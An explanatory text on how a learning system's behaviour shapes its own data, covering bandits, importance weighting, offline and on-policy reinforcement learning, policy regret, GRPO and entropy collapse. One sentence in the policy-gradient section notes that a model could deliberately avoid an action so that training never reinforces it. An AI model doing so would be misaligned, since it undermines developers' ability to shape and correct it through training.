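# When a learning system's behaviour determines its own data: online learning, active learning, and retrieval and memory

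## How a learner's behaviour can affect its own data

In machine learning, a training algorithm adjusts a model until it performs better on some body of data. The simplest theory assumes that the data was collected beforehand and that nothing the model does during training changes it. In many systems, however, the model's behaviour affects the data it learns from, and that data affects its later behaviour, which creates a feedback loop. A language model that practises mathematics problems learns from solutions it wrote itself, and a shop's recommender system learns from clicks on the products it selected. Researchers study versions of this loop in reinforcement learning, in active learning (where the algorithm picks the examples that people label for it) and in "bandit" problems, named after the slot machine, whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing it.

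When a learner's behaviour affects the data it learns from, this can make an early mistake persist. It can also let the learner correct mistakes that a fixed dataset would leave in place.

### The loop in symbols

Some learning systems have no loop between their behaviour and their data. A photo classifier, for example, trains on pictures that people have labelled with the right answer, such as "cat". The standard theory assumes that each picture is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. The classifier's response to a picture depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, which are written together as θ. A gradient update calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error on the current examples, then moves every weight a small step in that direction. Training repeats this many times, and the weights never influence which pictures come next.

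In a system that acts, the weights set a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next. A rollout is a record of one complete attempt at a task and its outcome. The outcome usually includes a reward, a number that scores what the system did. A reward carries less information than a label, because a score of 0 for one answer doesn't show which other answer would have scored 1. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to change the weights, often through a rule called the policy gradient, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

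Two statements describe the whole cycle:

$$D_t \sim P(\cdot \mid \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, D_t)$$

On the left, the data of round t are drawn at random from a distribution P that depends on the current weights. On the right, an update rule U turns the current weights and the new data into the next weights. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the training of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, in nearly this form. The policy fills a buffer with rollouts, the algorithm takes several gradient steps on them, and the updated policy fills the next buffer.

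The right-hand statement also holds for the photo classifier, but the left-hand one does not, because the classifier's data come from a P that does not depend on θ_t. Learning in rounds does not by itself create that dependence. A weather model that updates every evening on the day's temperatures learns online, but its forecasts do not affect the temperatures. Even when the data do depend on θ_t, the system does not fully control them, since P also includes the tasks, the users, the grader and chance. Deciding whether θ_t belongs in the formula for a particular system can take some care, as the next section discusses.

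When a learner's behaviour affects its own data, a data point can affect later learning in two ways. Updates that use the point change the weights, which Liu and colleagues call the optimisation effect. The changed policy then collects different data, which they call the sampling effect. Supervised training on a fixed dataset has only the optimisation effect.

On-policy data come from the current version of the policy being trained, while off-policy data come from an earlier version or another source, such as a stronger model or a human expert. In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. PPO, for example, takes several gradient steps on each buffer of data, so by the last step the data come from a slightly outdated policy.

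### Changing the weights and changing the context

A language model's behaviour also depends on its context, the text it is given when it answers, which can include instructions, documents and perhaps notes on earlier work. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write the policy as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, the probability of each action under weights θ given context c. Experience can therefore change behaviour by changing either θ or c. An agent that records its attempts and reads the record before the next task may act quite differently even though its weights have not changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between gradient updates and changes to the information around a fixed model.

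New context takes effect on the next task without any training, but the context has limited room and the model must process all of it each time. Weight updates take up no room in the context, but they take a lot of computation, and an update that helps one task can harm another. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that people can inspect an external memory and in principle undo changes to it, whereas changes to the weights are hard to audit.

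Mirtaheri and colleagues measured both routes on 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned only from its own attempts and the feedback on them. Without adaptation, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping past attempts in the context raised this to 49.4% under the best policy for choosing them, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%. Most of the gain came with the weights frozen, so anyone who checks only for weight updates could miss most of the effect of experience on such an agent.

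### Two options, and a learner that gives up too soon

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Option B always gives 0.5. A is better by 0.1 a round on average, but the learner has to find that out. It tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far, choosing A if they tie. It sees only the reward of the option it took, which is called partial feedback. With full feedback, it would see both rewards every round.

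With probability 0.4, the first try of A gives no reward. A's average is then 0 and B's is 0.5, so the learner switches to B. B gives exactly 0.5 every time, so neither average changes and the learner never tries A again.

A good first try does not make A safe. If A pays 1 and then 0 twice, its average drops to 1/3 and the learner leaves for good; that path has probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.096. In general the learner abandons A the first time A's failures outnumber its successes. To find the total chance, keep a score that starts at 0, rises by 1 with each success and falls by 1 with each failure. The learner leaves when the score first hits −1. Let r be the probability that it ever does. Either the first try fails, with probability 0.4, or it succeeds and the score must later fall by one step twice over, each time with probability r. So

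$$r = 0.4 + 0.6\,r^2$$

which has the solutions 1 and 2/3. The score drifts upward in the long run, so the smaller one applies. This is the old gambler's ruin problem, and for a fall of one step the answer is simply 0.4/0.6. Two times in three, the learner ends up permanently with the worse option.

A second learner might draw A 100 times regardless of the early results and only then take the average. That average would be 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. The first learner faces the same option and computes the same kind of average, but its error lasts because it has stopped collecting the data that would correct it.

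More tries at the start help less than one might expect. With ten compulsory tries of A instead of one, the learner still abandons it about 41% of the time. In the general case, set as an exercise in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the learner starts with a fixed number of tries of two options, and its chance of permanently dropping the better one is at least on the order of the gap between their average payoffs.

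Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use almost the same example, with a sure 1/2 against a coin that pays 3/4 of the time, and they attribute the problem to partial feedback rather than to data arriving in sequence. The two-option learner is consistent with this. If it can see what A would have paid while it takes B, A's average climbs back towards 0.6 and the learner returns to A. Otherwise, it has to explore on purpose. The simplest scheme takes a random option in a small fraction of rounds, which gives up a little reward each time but keeps adding data about A.

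According to Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, this kind of failure is typical when a learner simply picks among separate options by past results. They also list exceptions. A learner that never explores can do nearly as well as possible when the situations it meets vary enough to make it try different options anyway. It can also do well when a very large number of options are almost equally good.

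### Why the errors lean one way

The learner in the example also makes the opposite mistake, but soon corrects it. If A were the worse option and began with a lucky streak, the learner would keep choosing it, and further draws would reveal the error. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Repeating what worked produces a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones.

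This bias can arise even when the learner doesn't abandon an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) describes a learner that makes two draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, it makes ten more draws, and if negative, only one more. The expected average of all its draws is then −0.141 instead of 0, because the later draws dilute a positive first average more than a negative one. A first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6, on average, after ten more draws, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more. An average is unbiased when the sample size is fixed in advance, but not when early results decide how many draws follow. Denrell notes that the bias fades as samples accumulate, but this doesn't help the learner that has stopped sampling A.

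### Importance weighting

An analyst can give more weight to data points in the record that the system was less likely to collect. Importance weighting does this by weighting each point in inverse proportion to the probability that the system collected it.

Suppose a system chooses A at random in 10% of rounds and B in the rest, and someone wants to use its log to estimate the average reward from always choosing A. In 1,000 rounds, the system chooses A about 100 times, and about 60 of those choices earn a reward of 1. Weighting each reward by 1/0.1, or 10, gives a total of 600 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.6 per round, which is the correct average. But the estimate's standard error is about 0.075, nearly five times what it would be with 1,000 actual draws of A.

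When a new policy assigns probabilities to several actions, the weight used to assess it is the probability it gives the logged action, divided by the probability the logging policy gave that action. This requires the logging policy to have given a positive probability to every action the new policy might take (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020, *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*).

The greedy learner violates that condition. Once it has left A, it takes A with probability zero, so the log from then on contains no payoffs from A to reweight. Over those rounds, the weighted estimate for "always take A" is 0, however many rounds there are. Sachdeva and colleagues prove more generally that the estimate leaves out exactly the reward the new policy would have earned on actions the log could never contain. In effect, it scores those actions as zero. That makes A look worthless here, but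 where rewards run from −1 to 0, it gives unlogged actions the best possible score. In their illustration, a policy worth −0.7 can be chosen over one worth −0.1, even with unlimited data, if the worse policy takes unlogged actions 60% of the time.

A system that always makes the same choice in the same situation never records the rewards of the alternatives. In a toy example from *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), the logger always shows three items in one order, so weighting whole rankings covers only one of the six possible orders. Sachdeva and colleagues tested forbidding the unlogged actions, filling in their rewards with predictions, and considering only policies that seldom take them. They found the last approach particularly effective. All three work around the missing rewards, which can be observed only by taking those actions.

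### The loop as a source of strength

The loop between a learner's behaviour and its data is often the reason a method works, so it is not a defect in itself. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that remove the loop but keep the data.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari games. In each pair, only the active agent chose moves. The passive agent had the same architecture and learned from the same data in the same order, but it generally failed to learn, even though the data was sufficient for the active agent. In a second version, they froze a trained agent and let an exact copy continue learning from the frozen agent's play. The copy's performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. Their explanation is that an active agent that overrates a move will play it and see the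 result, while a passive agent keeps the error. When the active agent made more random moves, its data covered more of the alternatives, and the passive agent came closer to matching its performance.

Training a language model on its own answers can also reduce forgetting, the loss of older abilities that often follows training on a new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning on a model's own answers with supervised training on correct answers from a larger model. On an arithmetic puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B gained 60.4 percentage points with reinforcement learning and lost nothing on its other tasks. With supervised training, it gained 25.5 points and lost 36.4 on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues then varied the other differences between the two methods and concluded that on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current version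 of the model, accounted for most of the protection. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had produced once, before training began, still caused severe forgetting, but regenerating the answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast, though its aim is to teach models to reason more briefly. The method samples fresh answers from the current policy and trains on the short, correct ones. This quickly shortened the model's answers while preserving accuracy. A variant that used the same filter but generated fifty steps' worth of data at a time shortened answers only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy.

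The on-policy method's advantage does not always hold. Chen and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and also studied a simplified mathematical version of their problem. In that version, the on-policy method forgot slightly more than the supervised one when the model could represent only a single cluster of behaviour. It forgot less when the model could represent old and new behaviour as separate clusters, which they consider closer to how real language models work.

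## Working out whether a system has this feedback loop

The name of a method often does not reveal whether a system that uses it has a feedback loop. "Online" learning, for instance, covers systems with a loop and systems without one. Four questions about where the data comes from and where it goes usually settle the matter:

1. Inputs: who or what chooses the situations the system meets?
2. Outcomes: does the system's action affect the outcome or label that goes on record?
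3. Records: which records do people or programs keep for learning, and which do they drop?
4. Updates: what do the records change, and when? They might change the weights, a memory, a successor model, or nothing.

A system has a feedback loop if its behaviour affects the inputs, the outcomes or the choice of records, and the records then change something that its later behaviour depends on. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the loops in automated decisions similarly, by the part of the process that a decision affects.

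### How to answer each question

A system can affect its inputs without selecting them. Pagan and colleagues describe speech assistants that work better for native speakers than for other people. Non-native speakers stop using them, so new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and a model trained on those recordings may work even less well for non-native speakers. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term auto-induced distribution shift for a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. They contrast this with a crash-prediction system that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, where the snow changes the data regardless of what the system does.

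For outcomes, the test is whether the recorded outcome would be the same if the system had acted differently. A temperature reading is the same whatever the forecast was. But a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Krueger and colleagues point out that a good collision alarm leads drivers to brake, which prevents the crashes it warns of. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) models online learning in which the learner's output does not affect its inputs, but some labels may be its own earlier predictions, and the learner cannot tell which.

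Sometimes the system's decision determines whether a record exists. Employers learn about the skills of only the people they hire, and lenders learn whether people repay only if they give them a loan. Pagan and colleagues note that there is no loop of this type if records enter the dataset regardless of the decision, even if the dataset grows and the model keeps retraining on it. People can also make the dataset depend on the system's behaviour after the data is collected, for example by keeping only the conversations that users rated highly.

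Finally, the records have to change something. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write an agent's update as

$$\Pi' = f(\Pi, \tau, r)$$

where Π is the agent before the update, τ is the record of what it did and r is the feedback it received. Π includes the weights, but also the prompt, the memory, the tools and the way the parts fit together. A script that an agent saves and uses again next week is therefore an update, just as a gradient step is. Gao and colleagues count only updates with a lasting effect on behaviour, which leaves out an agent that merely follows an instruction in front of it.

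Whether a system has this feedback loop can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A company may train each of its models on a fixed dataset, with no loop during training. But if each dataset includes conversations with the previous model, the product line has a loop that takes one model generation to complete.

### Ten common set-ups

The table applies the four questions to the standard version of each set-up. A particular product may differ, so all four are worth asking again.

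| Set-up | Who or what chooses the inputs? | Does the action affect the recorded outcome? | Which records remain? | What do they change, and when? | Loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on a fixed set | Whoever built the dataset | No | The whole dataset | Weights, during training | No |
| Online learning with full feedback | The environment | Only if the environment reacts | Every option's outcome | Weights, each round | Only if the environment reacts |
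| Bandits (repeated choice with partial feedback) | The environment | Not in the basic version | The chosen option's outcome | Estimates of each option's value, each round | Yes |
| Offline reinforcement learning | An earlier policy or a person | No, the outcomes are already in the log | The existing log | Weights, during training | No |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | The task, and the policy's own earlier moves | Yes | Fresh rollouts | Weights, after each batch | Yes |
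| Reinforcement learning with a replay buffer | The task, and the policy's own earlier moves | Yes | Rollouts from many recent policies | Weights, throughout training | Yes, with a delay |
| Pool-based active learning | The learner's acquisition rule, from a fixed pool | No | The examples it asked people to label | Weights, after new labels arrive | Yes |
| Retrieval from a fixed corpus | The user | No lasting effect | None for learning | Nothing after the task | No |
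| An agent that writes its own memory | The user, and the agent's own earlier moves | Yes | The notes it writes | Memory, from the next task on | Yes |
| A deployed model retrained on its users | Users, who may leave or change their habits | Often | Whatever the company logs and selects | Weights or a successor, at the next retraining | Yes |

Active learning has this feedback loop even though the learner doesn't change the world. The learner has no effect on the correct label for a photo of a cat, but its current weights determine whether anyone labels that photo.

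### Offline reinforcement learning cuts the loop

Reinforcement learning with a replay buffer is easy to confuse with offline reinforcement learning, because both use data from other policies. A replay buffer stores past experience that the learner trains on. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes how each successive policy adds experience to the buffer, and the next policy trains on the mixture and then collects more. Much of the data is old, but the learner's behaviour still determines what is added next. In offline reinforcement learning, a person or another policy collected the data once, and the learner adds nothing to it during training.

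A single setting can determine whether an algorithm has this feedback loop. Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, alternates between acting for S steps and making G gradient updates from a buffer of stored experience. Filling the buffer beforehand and setting S to 0 makes it an offline method, though not always an effective one.

Removing the feedback loop allows reinforcement learning where trial and error would be dangerous, such as in choosing treatments for patients. But the learner then cannot explore. If the log contains no example of a good treatment plan, the learner may have no way to discover one.

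It also cannot practise recovering from its own mistakes. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a task of H steps, where the learner sees the correct action for every situation in its data and errs with probability ε in situations like those. A single error can lead it to a situation unlike any in the data, where that error rate no longer applies and the learner may make a mistake at every remaining step. Because there are H steps at which this can happen, and up to H mistakes can result each time, the best possible bound on total mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner instead follows its own policy and an expert supplies the correct action in each situation it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, H²ε is 10 mistakes and Hε is 0.1.

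In Atari experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues, a passive agent learned from an active agent's play. Averaged over 57 games, the two agents preferred different moves in more than 75% of the situations in the data. A larger replay buffer helped the passive agent somewhat, but mostly by delaying its decline in performance.

However, "offline" describes only one training run. If a hospital uses the resulting policy, logs the new treatments and trains on them a year later, it has restored the feedback loop.

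### Online learning does not imply a loop

Theorists of online learning call whatever produces the data an "adversary", though it need not be hostile. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, while an adaptive adversary can respond to what the learner has done. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of an investor who holds one stock at a time. If the investor trades small sums, the trades have no measurable effect on prices, so the market is an oblivious adversary. The investor also has full feedback, because they can look up how every stock did that day.

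Under these two conditions, the learner's choices have no effect on what it learns. One can see this in Hedge, a standard algorithm that *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* covers in detail. Hedge starts each option with a weight of 1 and picks options with probability proportional to their weights. After every round, it multiplies the weight of each option a by $(1-\varepsilon)^{c_t(a)}$, where $c_t(a)$ is what a cost in that round, or would have cost, and ε here sets the speed of learning. After T rounds the weight is

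$$w_{T+1}(a) = (1-\varepsilon)^{c_1(a) + c_2(a) + \dots + c_T(a)}$$

This formula uses the costs but not the learner's choices, so two copies of Hedge given the same costs could pick different stocks every day for a year and still finish with identical weights.

With partial feedback, the investor would learn only how the purchased stock did, so the choice of stock would determine which costs the update could use. With an adaptive adversary, the costs depend on earlier choices. For example, a large fund's trades move prices, and a discount on a new product may win customers who later pay full price. Some feedback falls between full and partial. A shop that sells a song for $5 knows that the customer would also have paid $4, but not whether they would have paid $6.

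The remedy depends on which condition fails. If the environment is oblivious and the feedback is partial, the missing outcomes do not depend on what the learner did, so the learner can estimate them using exploration and importance weighting. If the environment reacts, a different sequence of actions would have led to different circumstances, which the learner cannot reconstruct by reweighting individual rounds.

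### Retrieval does not imply a loop either

Many language-model products search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the model's context before it answers. If the collection is read-only, the model's behaviour affects only which passages it reads. This can matter a good deal within a long task, since a poor first search may lead to a poor second one. But the context is discarded when the task ends, and the next task begins with the same weights and documents.

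The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of memory. Working memory holds information during a single task, factual memory holds what an agent has learned about its users and environment, and experiential memory improves its problem-solving as it completes tasks. Passages from a read-only collection enter only working memory, so a system needs storage it can write to in order to have a feedback loop between tasks.

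A builder can check whether anything carries over between tasks by giving the system one task, then a hundred others, then the first one again. If nothing carries over, the two answers to the first task should differ no more than they would if it were repeated immediately. They will differ more if, for example, the product saves the model's answers among the documents it searches or tunes its search ranking on earlier clicks. A product with either feature is a different system from the one in the table.

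### Policy regret

When the environment reacts to a learner, the learner's performance is harder to measure. The usual measure is regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what the best single option would have earned in the same rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, showed that this comparison is much less meaningful if the learner's choices affect later rounds.

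Suppose a news site leads each day with either a sensational story or a careful one. On any given day the sensational story gets more clicks, but it also puts some subscribers off returning the next day. The share of subscribers who click might look like this:

| Yesterday's story | Sensational story today | Careful story today |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 40% |
| Sensational | 20% | 10% |

Ordinary regret can be lower for a site that gets half as many clicks as another. A site that always runs sensational stories gets clicks from 20% of subscribers. Ordinary regret compares this with the 10% that a careful story would have got on those same days, after a sensational story the day before, so the site has no regret. Had it run careful stories all along, it would have got 40%. A site that does run careful stories every day gets that 40%, but its ordinary regret is 10 percentage points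 a day, because a sudden switch to a sensational story would have got 50%.

Policy regret makes the comparison with a whole alternative history. Let $r_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ be the reward in round t after the choices $x_1$ to $x_t$. Then

$$\text{ordinary regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a, \dots, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

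For a learner that chooses at random, both formulas use its expected reward. With an oblivious adversary, the learner's earlier choices don't affect $r_t$, so the two formulas agree. They disagree on the news site, where the sensational policy has a policy regret of 20 points a day and the careful one has none. Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret merely by creating conditions in which every option, including those it is compared with, does badly.

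They also prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. The proof uses an environment in which one particular first move causes a loss in every later round, whatever the learner does next. The learner cannot know which first move to avoid. If it makes that move, its ordinary regret is still zero, because no other choice in any later round would have reduced its loss.

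Guarantees on policy regret become possible when the environment responds only to the last m choices. Arora and colleagues' method holds each choice for a block of τ rounds and gives the learner only the average result. The first m rounds of a block may still reflect the previous choice, which adds about $Tm/\tau$ to the regret over T rounds. Longer blocks reduce this error but leave fewer results to learn from, and for a typical bandit algorithm the regret from having fewer results grows as $\sqrt{T\tau}$. The two terms balance when τ is about $T^{1/3}$, and policy regret then grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the blocks are 100 rounds long and the regret is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 against an oblivious adversary.

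Dekel, Ding and colleagues proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) that, with partial feedback, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain why a fixed penalty for switching options is enough to cause the difficulty. If the losses of two options wander up and down together, with a small constant gap between them, a learner that stays with one option sees only the wandering. It has to switch repeatedly to find out which option is better, incurring the penalty each time. With full feedback it would see both losses without switching, and regret could stay near $\sqrt{T}$.

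Ordinary and policy regret can also agree in an environment that reacts. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove that the two agree when two players use algorithms with low ordinary regret and neither algorithm changes its choices much in response to the opponent's last few moves. Readers who cancel a subscription after one bad week do not fit that description, so a safer test for a site with such readers is to run each editorial policy long enough for them to react and then compare the results.

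### Three worked classifications

A shop's support bot answers customers' questions from a fixed set of help pages. Customers choose what to ask, but the bot's answers affect whether their problems get solved, what they ask next and perhaps whether they come back. The shop keeps transcripts for complaints but doesn't use them to change the bot, its instructions or the help pages, so the bot has no feedback loop between conversations. It may well cause auto-induced distribution shift, for instance by driving away customers with difficult questions, but it learns nothing from the change. If staff start rewriting the help pages wherever the bot did badly, their edits create a feedback loop.

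A coding assistant suggests edits, and its developer retrains its weights every week on the ones that programmers accept. This system has a feedback loop through its inputs, its outcomes and its records. The programmers choose the tasks, but the code they bring increasingly contains the assistant's earlier suggestions. They accept or reject only the edits it shows them, so the feedback is partial, and the developer leaves rejected edits out of the training data.

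How the loop behaves depends on how the assistant chooses its suggestions. Say it can write a certain function in style X, which programmers accept 50% of the time, or style Y, which they accept 60% of the time. At first it suggests X in 80% of cases. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers accept 400 in style X and 120 in style Y. X has more accepted edits only because the assistant suggested it more often. Y's share has risen from 20% of the suggestions to 23% of the training data, and if each retraining reproduces the shares in its data, Y overtakes X after eight weeks. Now suppose the retraining schedule and the programmers' preferences stay the same, but the assistant always suggests whichever style is more common in its data. Programmers then never see Y, so no accepted edit uses it and the assistant stays with X permanently.

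The last system is an agent with frozen weights that maintains software and keeps notes for later tasks. Its users set the tasks, but its own actions determine much of what it sees during them and whether it succeeds. It also decides what to write in its notes, which change its memory and can affect its behaviour from the next task on. This is a feedback loop, even though no training takes place. If the agent tries a testing tool during a network failure and notes that the tool does not work, it may avoid the tool from then on and never collect the evidence that would correct the note. Wiping the notes after every task would remove this loop. If the company also trains its next model on the agent's transcripts, that creates a second loop through the weights, which wiping the notes would not remove.

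## Online reinforcement learning: training on the model's own attempts

In on-policy reinforcement learning, people choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but the model produces every attempt it learns from. Developers use this method to train language models on mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the result. Its reliance on the model's own attempts explains much of what it does well and why it struggles with problems the model almost never solves.

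### One round of training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language models on simple games such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Each round went like this:

1. The current policy made 16 attempts from each of 8 starting positions, or 128 rollouts in total.
2. A program gave each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm turned the rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an attempt did than a baseline, such as the average attempt at the same task.
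4. Gradient updates made actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely.
5. The updated policy made the next 128 attempts.

They ran 100 to 200 of these rounds. The rewards in step 2 apply only to what the model did in step 1, and the mathematics of step 4 shows why that matters.

### The policy gradient

The aim is to maximise the average reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

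where τ is a rollout, R(τ) is its reward, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that a policy with weights θ produces it. The weights affect how often each rollout happens but not what it earns. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so a sample of rollouts gives an estimate of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) completes the derivation by writing $p_\theta(\tau)$ as a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ. That leaves

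$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the action taken in situation $s_t$. The learner therefore needs no formula for how the environment works. It can also subtract from the reward any baseline that doesn't depend on the action. The average gradient stays the same, since the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of 1 is zero, but the estimate becomes less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage.

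Now take a single decision and give each action an adjustable score, so that an action's probability π is proportional to e raised to its score. If the model samples action a and the advantage is A, the score of every action b changes in proportion to

$$A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[b=a] - \pi(b)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the sampled action and 0 for the rest. For an action the model did not sample, its own reward appears nowhere in this expression. If the sampled action did well, the scores of all the others go down, including any that would have done better.

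The change in b's score, averaged over everything the policy might sample, is proportional to π(b)(Q(b) − V), where Q(b) is the average reward of b and V is the policy's average reward. Suppose method B solves a problem 90% of the time and method A solves it 50% of the time. If the model uses each method half the time, the average increase in B's score is proportional to 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. If the model uses B only 1% of the time, that product falls to about 0.004, roughly 25 times smaller, even though B's lead over the policy's average has grown from 0.2 to about 0.4.

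In a real model, all actions share the same weights, so training on one problem can make an untried action on another problem more likely. But the reward that the untried action would have earned doesn't affect this change. In principle, a model could prevent training from reinforcing an action by deliberately avoiding it, as a later section discusses.

### A group of eight attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, makes several attempts at each prompt and compares them with one another. In a group of G attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt i is

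$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer gets this same advantage. Suppose one of 8 attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.38.

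| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

When all 8 attempts fail, the reward gives the update no direction, even if some attempts came close. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^8$. When p is 1%, that chance is 7.7%, so the model would need about 13 groups on average to find a success. When p is 0.1%, the chance is 0.8%, and the model would need about 125 groups. Groups of 64 attempts raise the chances to 47% and 6%, but each group takes eight times as much compute.

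Very easy problems also rarely produce a mixed group of right and wrong attempts. A model that succeeds 99% of the time produces one only 7.7% of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems the model solves sometimes, and which problems those are depends on the current policy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards any group that is all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed groups, as *APR* (2026) describes. This avoids wasted updates, but a problem the model never solves then has no effect on training. Discarding groups also means that the policy influences which problems it trains on, even when people have fixed the problem set.

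Dividing by the standard deviation is also optional. It gives a lone success 2.65 times the weight of a success in an evenly split group, versus 1.75 times if the algorithm only subtracts the mean. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some researchers drop the division because it overweights groups with little variation, but a lone success on a hard problem may be what the model should learn from.

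Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested whether help with hard problems can overcome a lack of successful attempts. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and supplied each problem's physical set-up in five ways. The reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it. In this small experiment, the help did not measurably improve performance on new problems beyond ordinary reinforcement learning.

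### How the loop narrows behaviour

Training can make a model less likely to use a correct method because it uses that method less often than another correct one. Suppose that on one type of problem, a model uses method X 60% of the time, method Y 15% and method W 25%. X and Y always give the right answer, and W never does. The average reward is 0.75, so the formula above gives score changes of 0.15 for X, 0.0375 for Y and −0.1875 for W. After one update of this size, X rises to 65.8% and W falls to 19.6%, but Y also falls slightly, to 14.7%. The gap between the scores of X and Y keeps widening as long as the model makes some errors.

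Researchers measure this narrowing with entropy, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is zero when the model always makes the same choice and highest when all choices are equally likely. The update above lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.88.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found the same pattern in training runs that took no steps to preserve entropy. Across eleven models, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, and Cui and colleagues report that the models had made 76% of their eventual gains by then. A simple curve fitted the relation between entropy H and test score R:

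$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here a and b are constants they estimated for each model. If the curve holds, the score cannot exceed b − a, its value when the entropy reaches zero. They argue that entropy falls because most rewarded choices are ones the model already favours, and rewarding those lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare choice raises it.

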